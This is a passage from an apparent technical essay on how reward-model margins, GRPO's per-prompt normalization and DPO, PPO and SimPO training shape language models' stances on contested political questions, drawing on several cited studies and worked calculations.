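Without human votes on the same pairs, we can't tell whether these margins are too large. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) comes closer by comparing seven reward models with survey respondents. It converts each model's score r for each possible answer into a share proportional to e^r, then measures the distance between these shares and the respondents' choices, from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). On questions from PRISM, a dataset of conversations and feedback from people in many countries, the average distance was 0.07 for the best model and 0.27 for the worst.

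On a question with two answers and evenly divided respondents, a distance of 0.07 would mean that the model gives one answer a share of about 58%, which corresponds to a margin of 0.3. A distance of 0.27 would mean a share of about 80% and a margin of 1.4. So one reward model may come reasonably close to the flat scores that theory predicts, while another is far from them on the same questions.

Elle's comparison has two weaknesses for this purpose. Flat scores best match groups whose own answers are spread out, which may partly explain why people with more extreme political views appeared poorly represented. The distance also depends on the scale of the scores. Elle argues that only the ranking matters for training, but Razin and colleagues' experiment with the shrunken ArmoRM shows that scale matters too.

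Whether a margin is small depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, which varies widely between models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten public reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The variance of the scores ranged from less than 0.001 in one model to about 12 in another. A margin of 0.04 is more than a standard deviation in the first model and about a hundredth of one in the second. Two models from the same developer also had different top-scoring answers, "love" in one and "freedom" in the other. Swapping one reward model for another may therefore change both the direction of a margin and its size relative to β.

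*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) converted several existing tests into pairs. On moral questions, five leading reward models preferred the action that follows a social norm over the one that breaks it in 88% to 95% of cases. People mostly agree on these pairs, because the test has an official right answer, so high accuracy on them is not evidence of how the models score contested questions such as euthanasia or eating meat.

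Their results on stereotypes are more useful here. Leading models scored the continuation that went against a stereotype higher for race and religion, but the stereotypical one higher for gender and profession. These preferences can average to near zero, as though the model had none. The same could happen in a study of political margins that averaged a left lean on climate with a right lean on taxes. Averaging absolute margins instead would bring back the problem that random error makes every margin positive.

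Ghazaryan and Dönmez also show that the wording of the prompt can matter more than the content of the pair. On one set of everyday moral judgments, a 70-billion-parameter model chose the acceptable action 39% of the time under their standard prompt and 99.6% of the time when the prompt included instructions. A margin measured with a single phrasing may therefore be very weak evidence of how the model treats the issue.

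### The missing measurement

A proper test would need pairs of responses that argue opposite sides of the same question equally well, with several versions of each argument so that differences in style average out. Enough people would have to vote on each pair to distinguish an even split from a 3:1 majority. Researchers would then train one reward model on all the votes and another on majority labels, and measure each model's signed margin in favor of a fixed side. They could compare this margin with the same model's margins on consensus pairs and with the spread of its scores over a policy's own answers.

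*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) shows that the human ratings needed to test this can be collected. In that study, 7,434 people on opposite sides of 20 political issues each rated four AI responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, approval averaged about 0.75 for responses written from a participant's own side and less than 0.5 for those from the other side. A reward model trained on the pooled ratings, with equal weight for each camp, should give the two sides' responses nearly equal scores. None of the reward model studies above combines such ratings with reward model scores for the same responses, so the size of the stance margin on political issues that split raters in half is still unknown.

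## Does normalizing rewards per prompt even out the pressure?

Some training algorithms normalize rewards per prompt, so a margin of 0.04 and a margin of 2.20 can produce the same update. This would remove the imbalance between contested and consensus prompts if reward models scored responses without error. But reward models do make errors, and on a nearly tied prompt, normalization mostly magnifies them.

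### How GRPO computes an advantage

The best-known algorithm of this kind is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning. It handles each prompt in four steps:

1. The policy samples a group of responses, often eight or sixteen.
2. A reward model, or a program that checks answers, scores each response.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from every score.
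4. It divides the results by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

The results, called advantages, set how strongly training reinforces or discourages each response. GRPO also caps the size of each update and keeps the usual KL penalty.

In the earlier example with two possible responses, we can set B's score to 0 because only differences between scores matter. After a 51:49 vote, A scores 0.04. If a group contains A twice and B twice, the mean is 0.02 and so is the standard deviation. Each score is therefore one standard deviation from the mean, which gives advantages of 1 for A and −1 for B. After a 90:10 vote, A scores 2.20, and the mean and standard deviation are also 55 times as large as before, but the advantages are still 1 and −1.

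Subtracting the mean doesn't cause this, because only the division changes what the policy is trained toward. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that subtracting the mean is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to comparing each response with the average of the others, and that training still aims to increase the expected reward.

### A 51% majority at full strength

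Without the division, the gradient on the log-odds of A was q(1 − q)m, where q is the policy's probability of giving A. The standard deviation of the rewards is m√(q(1 − q)). Dividing one by the other gives

normalized gradient = √(q(1 − q))

The margin has dropped out. At q = 1/2 the gradient is 0.5 for the 51:49, 60:40 and 90:10 prompts alike, and the 55-fold gap between the first and the last is gone. (In groups of eight the average is about 0.46, because small groups don't always contain both responses in equal numbers, but this too is the same for all three prompts.)

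*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) proves that with groups of two, the objective depends on which response scores higher but not by how much. For a contested prompt, this has much the same effect as training the reward model on majority labels, since a 51:49 vote counts as a clear win.

An exact tie, such as a 50:50 vote, is the exception. The scores are then all equal, and most implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is zero. If that constant is small enough, a vote of 50.1 to 49.9 still gives nearly the full push.

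The division also changes the final policy. GRPO usually applies the KL penalty outside the normalized reward, so dividing a prompt's rewards by 0.02 has the same effect on that prompt as leaving them unchanged and multiplying β by 0.02. A β of 0.1 then acts like 0.002. Without normalization, a 51:49 vote at β = 0.1 led to a policy that gives A 60% of the time. With normalization, the policy gives A almost every time. As it becomes more one-sided, the spread of rewards shrinks, which weakens the penalty further.

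Someone who thinks RLHF undertrains contested questions might welcome the stronger gradient. But normalization stops the reward from being proportional to the vote, and defenders of a weak signal want to keep it proportional.

### When most of the spread is error

So far the scores were exact. Suppose instead that the reward model adds an independent random error to each sampled response, with a standard deviation of 0.5. That is a modest amount next to the 0.64 that a list could earn over prose. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, point out that GRPO then divides by the square root of the true variance plus the error variance. In the two-response example,

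share of variance from true differences = q(1 − q)m² / (q(1 − q)m² + 0.25)

| Vote | Share from true differences | Average push toward A, no division | Average push toward A, with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51:49 | 0.2% | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 60:40 | 14% | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 90:10 | 83% | 0.55 | 0.46 |

After the division, the advantages have the same overall size on every prompt. But on the 51:49 prompt, 99.8% of their variance is error, and the part that systematically favors A is still 23 times smaller than on the 90:10 prompt. Normalization therefore evens out the total pressure much more than the useful pressure.

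The true differences supply the same 0.2% whether or not the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, but dividing changes how much the prompt counts. Without it, the scores on the 51:49 prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 1.2 on the 90:10 prompt, so the 51:49 prompt, whose scores are mostly noise, has less influence on the shared network. Dividing gives the two prompts equal influence.

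The harm from this depends on the kind of error. Errors that are independent across samples eventually average out, but it takes about 310 pairs for the random error in the average gap between A and B to fall to the size of the 51:49 margin. Until then, the updates mostly move the policy at random.

A trained reward model, however, gives the same text the same score every time, so its error on that text is fixed. If A and B are two fixed responses, each with its own error, the reward model ranks them in the wrong order 48% of the time after a 51:49 vote, 28% after a 60:40 vote, and 0.1% after a 90:10 vote. GRPO would push the policy at full strength in the wrong direction on nearly half of the 51:49 prompts.

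Real responses fall between these cases, because a policy rarely writes the same text twice. Errors specific to one phrasing tend to cancel out. The policy can learn errors tied to a common feature, such as lists or an eloquent tone, because they shift the reward in the same direction across many responses.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) also criticizes GRPO for standardizing scores without regard to how reliable they are. The same problem occurs in training image generators. When a reward model gives nearly identical scores to a group of images, the division turns the tiny gaps into large advantages, which *Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls "illusory advantage". The generator then learns to exploit the reward model's quirks.

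Normalization has less effect on stance when responses also differ in quality. In the earlier example, responses on each side of a contested question varied in quality with a standard deviation of 1, and the total reward variance was 1.0004. Dividing the rewards by the square root of that variance changes almost nothing, so the gradient on stance stays at 0.010. If responses to the 90:10 prompt vary in quality by the same amount, the gradient there is 0.37, or 37 times as large. Normalization gives a narrow stance majority full strength only when the responses differ in little else.

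### Why right-or-wrong rewards are different

Much of the research on GRPO's division concerns mathematics and similar tasks, where a program scores correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0. This is the two-response example with a margin that is always 1 and no error. Here q is the policy's success rate, and the division changes a prompt's gradient from q(1 − q) to √(q(1 − q)).

| Success rate | Gradient without division | Gradient with division |
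|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.01 | 0.10 |

This explains why some researchers say that GRPO overweights very easy and very hard prompts, while others say that prompts of moderate difficulty dominate. Both are correct. A prompt the policy solves half of the time has the largest gradient whether or not the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Its gradient is about 5.3 times that of a prompt solved 5% of the time without the division, and 2.3 times with it. GRPO overweights the extremes only compared with training on the plain success rate.

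Bay and Yearick prove an exact version for a single group. If k of G responses are correct, the update's strength is √(k(G − k))/G, and its direction is the average correct response minus the average wrong one. With eight responses, the strength is 0.5 if four are correct, 0.33 if one is, and zero if all or none are.

They applied the large-group formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems for which another team had recorded how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. Problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90% would supply 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. The share of the gradient from problems solved between 40% and 60% of the time would fall from 22.8% to 17.5%.

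The shift is smaller in practice, because small groups of answers to extreme problems are often all right or all wrong, and such groups contribute nothing to training. One simulation gave each of 6,000 prompts a single adjustable number instead of using a language model. With groups of eight, the share of the extreme problems rose from 14.3% to 17.0%. GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts to 99%, compared with 88% without the division.

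GRPO may still have a strong effect on contested prompts. With right-or-wrong rewards, a small spread means the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. With preference rewards, the spread can also be small because raters disagree, and dividing by it then removes the only trace of their disagreement.

### The case for dividing

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, argue that dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards works as an adaptive step size. For a simplified policy and right-or-wrong rewards, they prove that a prompt's reward variance limits how sharply its objective curves. When the variance is low, the gradient changes slowly, so the larger step that the division produces is less likely to overshoot. Under further assumptions, including that updates on different prompts don't interfere, normalizing gives a better guarantee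 of convergence.

They tested the idea on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, using three algorithms that differed only in how they scaled rewards. One divided them by each prompt's own standard deviation, one divided them by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and one didn't divide them. On grade-school problems, all three performed alike for the first 100 steps. By step 300, the per-prompt version was ahead of the undivided one by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones. The lead then narrowed but didn't disappear.

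Results for a 7-billion-parameter model were mixed. In a single run on harder problems, per-prompt division again came first and no division last. Over three runs on problems the model could already mostly solve, the three algorithms finished too close to distinguish. Ge and colleagues had predicted this, because the benefit of per-prompt division depends on variance differing across prompts.

The argument about step size carries over to contested prompts surprisingly well. In the two-response example, the curvature of the expected reward is proportional to the margin, just as the gradient is, so a larger step on a 51:49 prompt wouldn't overshoot. But the proof assumes the reward is exact. If the reward model ranks the two responses in the wrong order, a larger step does harm by moving the policy further toward the response that raters don't prefer. This is rarely a concern for mathematics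 answers that have been checked, but it is the main concern when raters are almost evenly split.

### Experiments with learned rewards

Li and colleagues ran the most relevant test, since their reward model was a Bradley–Terry model trained on preferences. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real user prompts, with eight responses per prompt, and compared ordinary GRPO with a version that subtracted the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. GPT-4o judged the responses on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, two standard tests of response quality. They also used NoveltyBench, which counts how many answers with different meanings a model gives to the same prompt.

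| Measure | Before training | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | 31.9% | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| ArenaHard win rate, creative writing | 7.1% | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Distinct answers on NoveltyBench | 5.28 | 2.08 | 2.28 |

Dropping the division also raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 5.3 and 3.5 points in two versions that added a bonus for variety. It made little difference on math problems with right-or-wrong rewards. This fits Li and colleagues' explanation that normalization helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together.

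The ablation doesn't isolate that explanation, however, because removing the division changes not only the balance between prompts but also the overall size of the updates and the strength of the reward relative to the KL penalty. A third version that divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch would have helped separate these effects. The study also measured average quality, which doesn't show whether quality on contested prompts rose, fell or stayed the same. Training cut the number of distinct answers by more than half in both versions, so the division can explain only a small part of the lost variety.

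*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) studied language models acting as agents, which take several steps to complete a task. The researchers sorted training prompts into six equal groups by reward variance and measured the gradients in each. The gradient from the task reward grew steadily with the variance, while the gradient from the KL penalty and a similar term stayed flat. On prompts with little variance, these two terms could therefore dominate the update, and the remaining task gradient carried almost no useful signal.

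For a contested prompt, this suggests that when reward differences are weak, the KL penalty mainly keeps the policy near the reference policy. GRPO's division causes a different problem, because it restores the reward's influence but much of that influence may be noise. *RAGEN-2* used rewards for task success, so it supports the general mechanism but doesn't show how large either effect is for human preferences.

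Dropping the division can also go badly wrong. *GDPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, using one reward for the right call and another for the right format. Ordinary GRPO produced the correct format 76% of the time on average over five runs. Without the division, the figure was 0%, although average accuracy hardly changed. The paper's proposed method, which normalizes each reward separately, reached 81%. A developer who combines a preference score with other rewards could run into a similar problem.

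### Training on votes instead of scores

GRPO's division can produce majority rule even when a developer tries to avoid the pooled score by having the model forecast how raters will vote. Suppose a share p of raters prefers A, and the model forecasts that a randomly chosen rater will pick A with probability f. The developer draws one rater, penalizes each forecast in the group by its squared error, and repeats this with many raters.

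If the rater picks A, raising the forecast slightly improves the score in proportion to 1 − f. If the rater picks B, it worsens the score in proportion to f. The average push on the forecast is therefore proportional to

p(1 − f) − (1 − p)f = p − f

It stops when the forecast equals the true share. But the spread of scores within the group is also proportional to 1 − f in the first case and to f in the second, as long as the forecasts in the group lie close together. Dividing by the spread cancels both factors and leaves

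p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This no longer depends on the forecast. If 60% of raters prefer A, the push stays positive until the model forecasts that A is certain to win.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows this kind of overconfidence for random outcomes in general and finds that removing the division makes the advantage estimates roughly unbiased. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast events, adds that the distortion can also flatten a forecast or shift it between outcomes, depending on the scoring rule. The forecast's target stays correct only if the scores have the same spread under every outcome.

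Results on survey questions are less dramatic. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) trained models with and without the division on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of opinion questions from international surveys. With groups of two, models scored 0.508 with the division and 0.491 without it (lower is better), which the paper treats as no real difference. With groups of four, the division did slightly worse, at 0.207 compared with 0.181. In a separate test with a reward for diverse answers, the division moved the policy's final balance between two answers by up to 0.19, and the shift rose and fell irregularly with group size. These rewards depended on what else was in the group, unlike an ordinary pooled score.

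### Other ways to scale the rewards

The simplest alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Another alternative divides every advantage by the standard deviation of the whole batch. The table compares their gradients on the two-response prompts, assuming exact scores, a policy that gives A half the time, and a batch with equal numbers of each prompt.

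| Method | 51:49 | 60:40 | 90:10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by each prompt's spread (GRPO) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No division (Dr. GRPO) | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Division by the batch's spread | 0.016 | 0.16 | 0.85 |

Batch-wide scaling keeps the 55-fold gap between prompts while correcting for the reward model's overall scale, which can differ enormously from one reward model to another. A developer could then swap reward models without finding a new β each time. Batch-wide scaling seems the better choice for anyone who wants the strength of the signal to reflect the strength of the vote, although Ge and colleagues found it less effective than per-prompt division on mathematics.

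DAPO, a third variant, keeps the division but discards groups in which every response gets the same reward. Bay and Yearick estimate that with eight responses per group, 44% of groups on Big-Math would meet this condition. The rule saves computation on right-or-wrong tasks, but it has almost no effect on contested prompts, because a reward model's decimal scores rarely tie exactly. In the two-response example, all eight responses would be identical in fewer than 1% of groups, and every other group would be kept with its advantages at full size.

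The filter in *RAGEN-2* is stricter: it ranks prompts by reward variance and keeps the highest until they account for a set share of the total variance. If a batch contained one prompt of each kind with exact scores, and the filter kept 90% of the variance, only the 90:10 prompt would remain. If every score had an error with a standard deviation of 0.5, all three would pass, because the errors would add variance to the contested prompts. The filter would thus drop near-tied prompts that the reward model scores accurately and keep those it scores badly. A reward model that also estimates its own uncertainty might avoid this, since the algorithm could compare the spread of scores with the expected error.

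The effect on contested questions depends heavily on which of these methods developers use with preference rewards. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents GRPO with division by the standard deviation as the template that practitioners already use. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the division even though it aims to make a model represent several viewpoints. Li and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 among the models that use GRPO or one of its variants, but some variants omit the division, so this doesn't show whether a given model's developers divided its preference rewards. Research papers are also limited evidence of how companies train the models they release.

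### Normalizing within each preference group

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, change what each reward is compared with. Their method, Personalized GRPO, sorts users into clusters with similar preferences and keeps a running mean and standard deviation of all the rewards each cluster has produced. A response's advantage is

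(reward − cluster's mean) / cluster's standard deviation

The algorithm divides rewards by the cluster's long-run spread rather than the spread on each prompt, so it doesn't magnify tiny differences between responses that score about the same. This also puts rewards from different clusters on a common scale, so users who are harder to please don't count for less.

The main test used MovieLens-1M, a record of the films that about 6,000 people watched. Given a user's profile and history, Qwen3-8B picked the next film from four candidates. It chose correctly 65.77% of the time when trained with Personalized GRPO and 63.79% with ordinary GRPO. In a second comparison on the same dataset and model, the figures were 75.66% for Personalized GRPO and 71.90% for ordinary GRPO. The gap between the best-served and worst-served clusters was 11.3 points with Personalized GRPO and 12.5 with ordinary GRPO.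 The gain disappeared when the researchers assigned users to clusters at random, so it seems to depend on grouping people correctly.

According to the paper, ordinary GRPO favors the majority by treating different users' rewards as interchangeable. This explanation is less convincing, because in the paper's own description all the responses in a GRPO group answer one user's prompt, so the group mean never mixes two users' rewards. The benefit may instead come from the more stable estimate of the spread.

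The film task also has little in common with a pooled reward on a contested question. The model chooses a film for a specific user, and the reward depends on what that user watched. The model can choose different films for two users with opposite tastes and earn the full reward for both. If developers had the same information about users' views on handguns, they could train the policy on a separate reward for each camp. In the earlier example of a polarized group, the margin within each camp would then be 5, so the signal would not be weak.

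*From Correctness to Preference* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) takes a similar approach with individual users. Its method gives each response one reward for general quality and another for how well it suits the user. It normalizes the quality reward within the group of responses, as GRPO does, and scales the personal reward by that user's past rewards. This keeps a shared standard of quality separate from personal taste, but the system must also be able to identify the user and have a reward model that can predict that person's preferences.

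A pooled reward model has neither kind of information. If Personalized GRPO has only one cluster, it divides every advantage by the same running standard deviation, which Wang, Peters and colleagues recognize as ordinary global scaling. The 90:10 prompt then exerts 55 times as much pressure as the 51:49 prompt, as it did before normalization.

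## Do models' stances on contested questions move during training?

If RLHF gives models little training signal on contested questions, their stances on those questions should change little during it. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, saved copies of several models throughout post-training and asked every copy the same questions. They found that supervised fine-tuning on example answers largely set the models' stances, and that later training on preferences changed them little. This is roughly what the claim about uneven optimization predicts, but their explanation does not involve disagreement among raters.

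### How the study measured stances

The questions come from prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for PRISM. GPT-4o rephrased the prompts as questions, and the researchers kept only those it classified as having several perspectives. The final set has 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty.

Each copy of a model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probabilities that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral, and the researchers averaged these probabilities over the topic's 50 questions. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications by hand and agreed with 92%. A shift of 0.10 toward support means that the average probability of support rose by ten percentage points.

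Some of the topic labels are ambiguous. GPT-4o judged answers about family life by whether they supported "family and relationship values", but traditionalists and their critics might both claim to support those values. Results on abortion or immigration are easier to interpret.

### Fine-tuning on example answers

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models, which had only been pretrained: Llama-3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen-3 with 4 and 8 billion. The training data was either WildChat, which contains real conversations between users and a chatbot, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and answers.

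Developers use the WildChat and Alpaca datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions, but training on them also shifted Llama-3-3B's stance on immigration. Training on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with most of the change in the first 9% of training steps. Training on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The models had picked up the stances in the data. Of the examples related to the study's questions, 72% were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive in Alpaca.

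A short calculation shows why fine-tuning can change a stance that RLHF would leave alone. Suppose that a share p of the example answers argue for a handgun ban, and that the model does so with probability q. Fine-tuning raises the average log-probability of the examples,

p · ln q + (1 − p) · ln(1 − q)

and the slope of this with respect to the model's log-odds is p − q. If the model argues for a ban 70% of the time and the examples are evenly divided, the slope is −0.2, and it stays negative until the model reaches 50%. A reward model that scores both sides equally gives a slope of zero, so the model stays at 70%.

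Part of the measured shift is probably just the model learning to answer questions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, found that three base models picked the first option on at least 94.9% of multiple-choice opinion questions, regardless of its content. A base model's apparent stance is therefore a poor baseline for measuring change, and comparing fine-tuning with later stages exaggerates fine-tuning's effect on opinions.

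### What preference training added

The researchers then trained the fine-tuned models on preferences with three algorithms. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) is the standard form of RLHF, with a separate reward model and a KL penalty. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) has no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference policy. SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) also drops the reference policy and trains toward a fixed margin of the chosen response over the rejected one.

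The preference data came from UltraFeedback and Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. The table shows how the probability of each stance shifted after training on UltraFeedback.

| Topic and algorithm | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, PPO | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.01 |
| Abortion, DPO | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.06 |
| Abortion, SimPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Immigration, PPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
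| Immigration, DPO | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.10 |
| Immigration, SimPO | +0.18 | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| Climate change action, PPO | +0.20 | −0.18 | −0.01 |
| Climate change action, DPO | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Climate change action, SimPO | +0.27 | −0.24 | −0.03 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes "minimal". That describes PPO's shift of 0.05 on abortion, but not SimPO's shift of 0.27 on climate change, which is larger than the 0.15 increase in support on immigration from Alpaca. If a model's answers at two checkpoints were unrelated, the standard error of a shift averaged over 50 questions would be at most about 0.1. A shift of 0.05 could therefore be noise, but one of 0.27 probably isn't.

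Neutral answers also became less common in all nine cases. The paper doesn't name the model in this table, but the surrounding discussion is about Llama-3-3B after fine-tuning on WildChat. If that is the model, SimPO reversed almost half of the earlier move toward neutrality on immigration.

Refusals may explain this. Of the 500 neutral WildChat examples the researchers examined, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. Preference data that reward helpfulness presumably favor an answer over a refusal, and a model that stops refusing will take sides more often. In that case, raters' nearly unanimous preference for answers over refusals would have changed the model's stance on questions they disagree about.

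However, the data alone don't determine which side gains. PPO, SimPO and DPO used the same preference pairs, and all three reduced neutral answers on immigration and climate change. PPO and SimPO shifted those answers to support, while DPO shifted most of them to opposition.

### Pairs that take the same side

To explain why the shifts weren't larger, Bhatia and colleagues compared the stances of the two responses in each preference pair. In most pairs from both datasets, the stances were nearly the same, a pattern the researchers call a low value gap. The chosen response usually differed from the rejected one in length, tone or style, so the data provided little signal for changing the model's stance.

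A low value gap is different from disagreement among raters. In the earlier example, raters compare a clear case for a handgun ban with a garbled case for the same ban. Their agreement produces a large margin, but it is no evidence about whether the model should support a ban. Disagreement about stance can bring the scores closer together only if raters see responses that take different sides.

The remedies also differ. Hiring more raters or recording every vote does not help when both responses in a pair take the same side. Developers would first have to collect responses with opposing stances, and only then would it matter whether raters disagreed.

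An AI judge produced the ratings in UltraFeedback, so disagreement among human raters can't directly cause a weak signal about immigration in that dataset. The stable stances in this experiment are therefore poor evidence that disagreement shrinks margins, which is the first link in the argument.

### Pairs built to take opposite sides

Bhatia and colleagues next created preference data with a large value gap. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from the two preference datasets and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one supporting and one opposing response to each. The supporting response was always preferred in one version of the data and the opposing response in the other, so each version is equivalent to a unanimous vote on stance.

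The table gives the average shift toward the winning side, calculated across all 11 topics from the paper's results for Llama-3-3B.

| Fine-tuning data | Winning side | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Support | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| WildChat | Oppose | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Alpaca | Support | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Alpaca | Oppose | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

The paper reports identical shifts for Llama-3-3B and Qwen-3-4B after training on Alpaca, so at least one set of numbers is presumably a copying error.

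Preference training with DPO can greatly change a model's stances. After training on WildChat, DPO raised support for abortion by 0.84 when the preferred responses supported it, and raised opposition by 0.90 when they opposed it. Bhatia and colleagues say that DPO strengthens stances the model already has and shifts it only partway toward others. That fits their results on immigration, but a 0.90 rise in opposition to abortion leaves little room for any other stance.

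They attribute PPO's small shifts to the KL penalty, and lowering the penalty did allow larger ones. But if the Alpaca figures are right, PPO raised opposition by as much as 0.54 from that starting point, so the penalty can't be the whole explanation. PPO learns only from the policy's own responses. After WildChat, Llama-3-3B must have been neutral on abortion at least 86% of the time, because DPO later reduced its neutral answers by that much. PPO would therefore have had few one-sided answers to reinforce, and this lack of variety can stall learning even when raters strongly prefer one side. DPO avoids this problem because it trains on prepared pairs, whatever the policy would have written.

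DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of the other two algorithms, which also weakens the comparison between them. Learning rates aren't strictly comparable across algorithms, but a difference this large could account for much of DPO's lead over SimPO, which trains on prepared pairs in much the same way.

The low value gap explains the DPO results best. DPO raised support for abortion by 0.07 on UltraFeedback and by 0.84 on the synthetic pairs. The PPO and SimPO results fit less well, assuming that the UltraFeedback table describes the same starting model. PPO raised support for climate action by 0.20 on UltraFeedback but by only 0.05 on synthetic pairs designed to raise it, and SimPO raised it by 0.27 and 0.24, respectively. UltraFeedback has more than six times as many pairs as the synthetic set, so training on it probably took more steps, which gave side effects such as fewer refusals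 longer to build up.

### Training on divided opinions

Liu and colleagues varied how divided the training data were, which makes their study more relevant to rater disagreement. They chose survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They built training sets in which the first group's answer was correct in 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10 percentage points. The main score is the share of a model's answers that match the first group's, out of those that match either group's.

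In one experiment, 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, were each trained on every mixture. DPO on an evenly divided mixture left each version's agreement close to its starting level, but a second round of supervised fine-tuning brought every version to equal agreement with both parties at some mixture between 40% and 60%.

The theory predicts this difference. DPO uses the same loss as the reward model, but replaces the margin with

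m = β · (change in the policy's log-odds of A against B)

When preferences are evenly divided, the loss is lowest at m = 0, where the log-odds haven't changed. A model that gives the Democratic answer 99% of the time has log-odds of 4.6. With β = 0.1, moving it to 50% requires a margin of −0.46, which corresponds to about 61% of preferences favoring the Republican answer. Liu and colleagues likewise found that DPO needed a clear majority of opposing opinions to neutralize an extreme starting preference, and that stronger starting preferences required larger majorities.

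This is the best evidence that evenly divided preferences preserve a model's existing stance, but it also shows that the effect is largely confined to near-ties. When the data were uneven, all five training sequences in the study amplified the imbalance on questions the training data covered, so a group that supplied 70% of the opinions got more than 70% of the model's agreement. Shifts on questions the data didn't cover went in the same direction but were smaller.

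Sequences that ended with GRPO amplified the majority least. Liu and colleagues suggest that once most sampled answers are the same, few differences in reward remain to learn from. Supervised fine-tuning also amplified imbalances, although the slope p − q suggests that the model's probabilities should stop changing once they match the proportions in the data. The amplification persisted when Liu and colleagues used the models' full answer probabilities instead of only the most probable answer, so the formula leaves out something important about how real networks learn.

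Multiple-choice questions make opposing stances easy to compare, but they remove the differences in style and quality that dominate ordinary preference pairs. A 60% majority for one stance might have much less effect on free-form answers.

### Other models across stages of training

OLMo 3 is useful here because its developers publish its training data and a checkpoint after each stage. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) asked four OLMo 3 checkpoints to agree or disagree with 239 policy statements from European voting guides. It sampled 30 answers to each of 72 versions of every statement. On eight broad policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, post-training changed the strength of the model's stances but not their direction.

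The political leaning of the data didn't change direction either. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.8 to 1 in the main pretraining data, 6.3 to 1 in the fine-tuning data and 4.5 to 1 in the preference data, though fewer than 3% of the documents in either post-training set had a clear leaning. The stances in the data correlated with the model's at 0.91 or more at every stage. Because all the datasets lean the same way, these correlations can't be used to tell which one the model learned from. The document counts also don't show whether chosen responses leaned differently from rejected ones, the difference that matters for DPO.

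By contrast, *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant correlation between models' views on US Supreme Court cases and their post-training data. The effect of ordinary post-training data on political stances is thus uncertain, but data chosen for their politics clearly shift them. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025), training on left-wing or right-wing views moved models in the intended direction on most policy issues. The effect was stronger toward the right because the models already leaned left.

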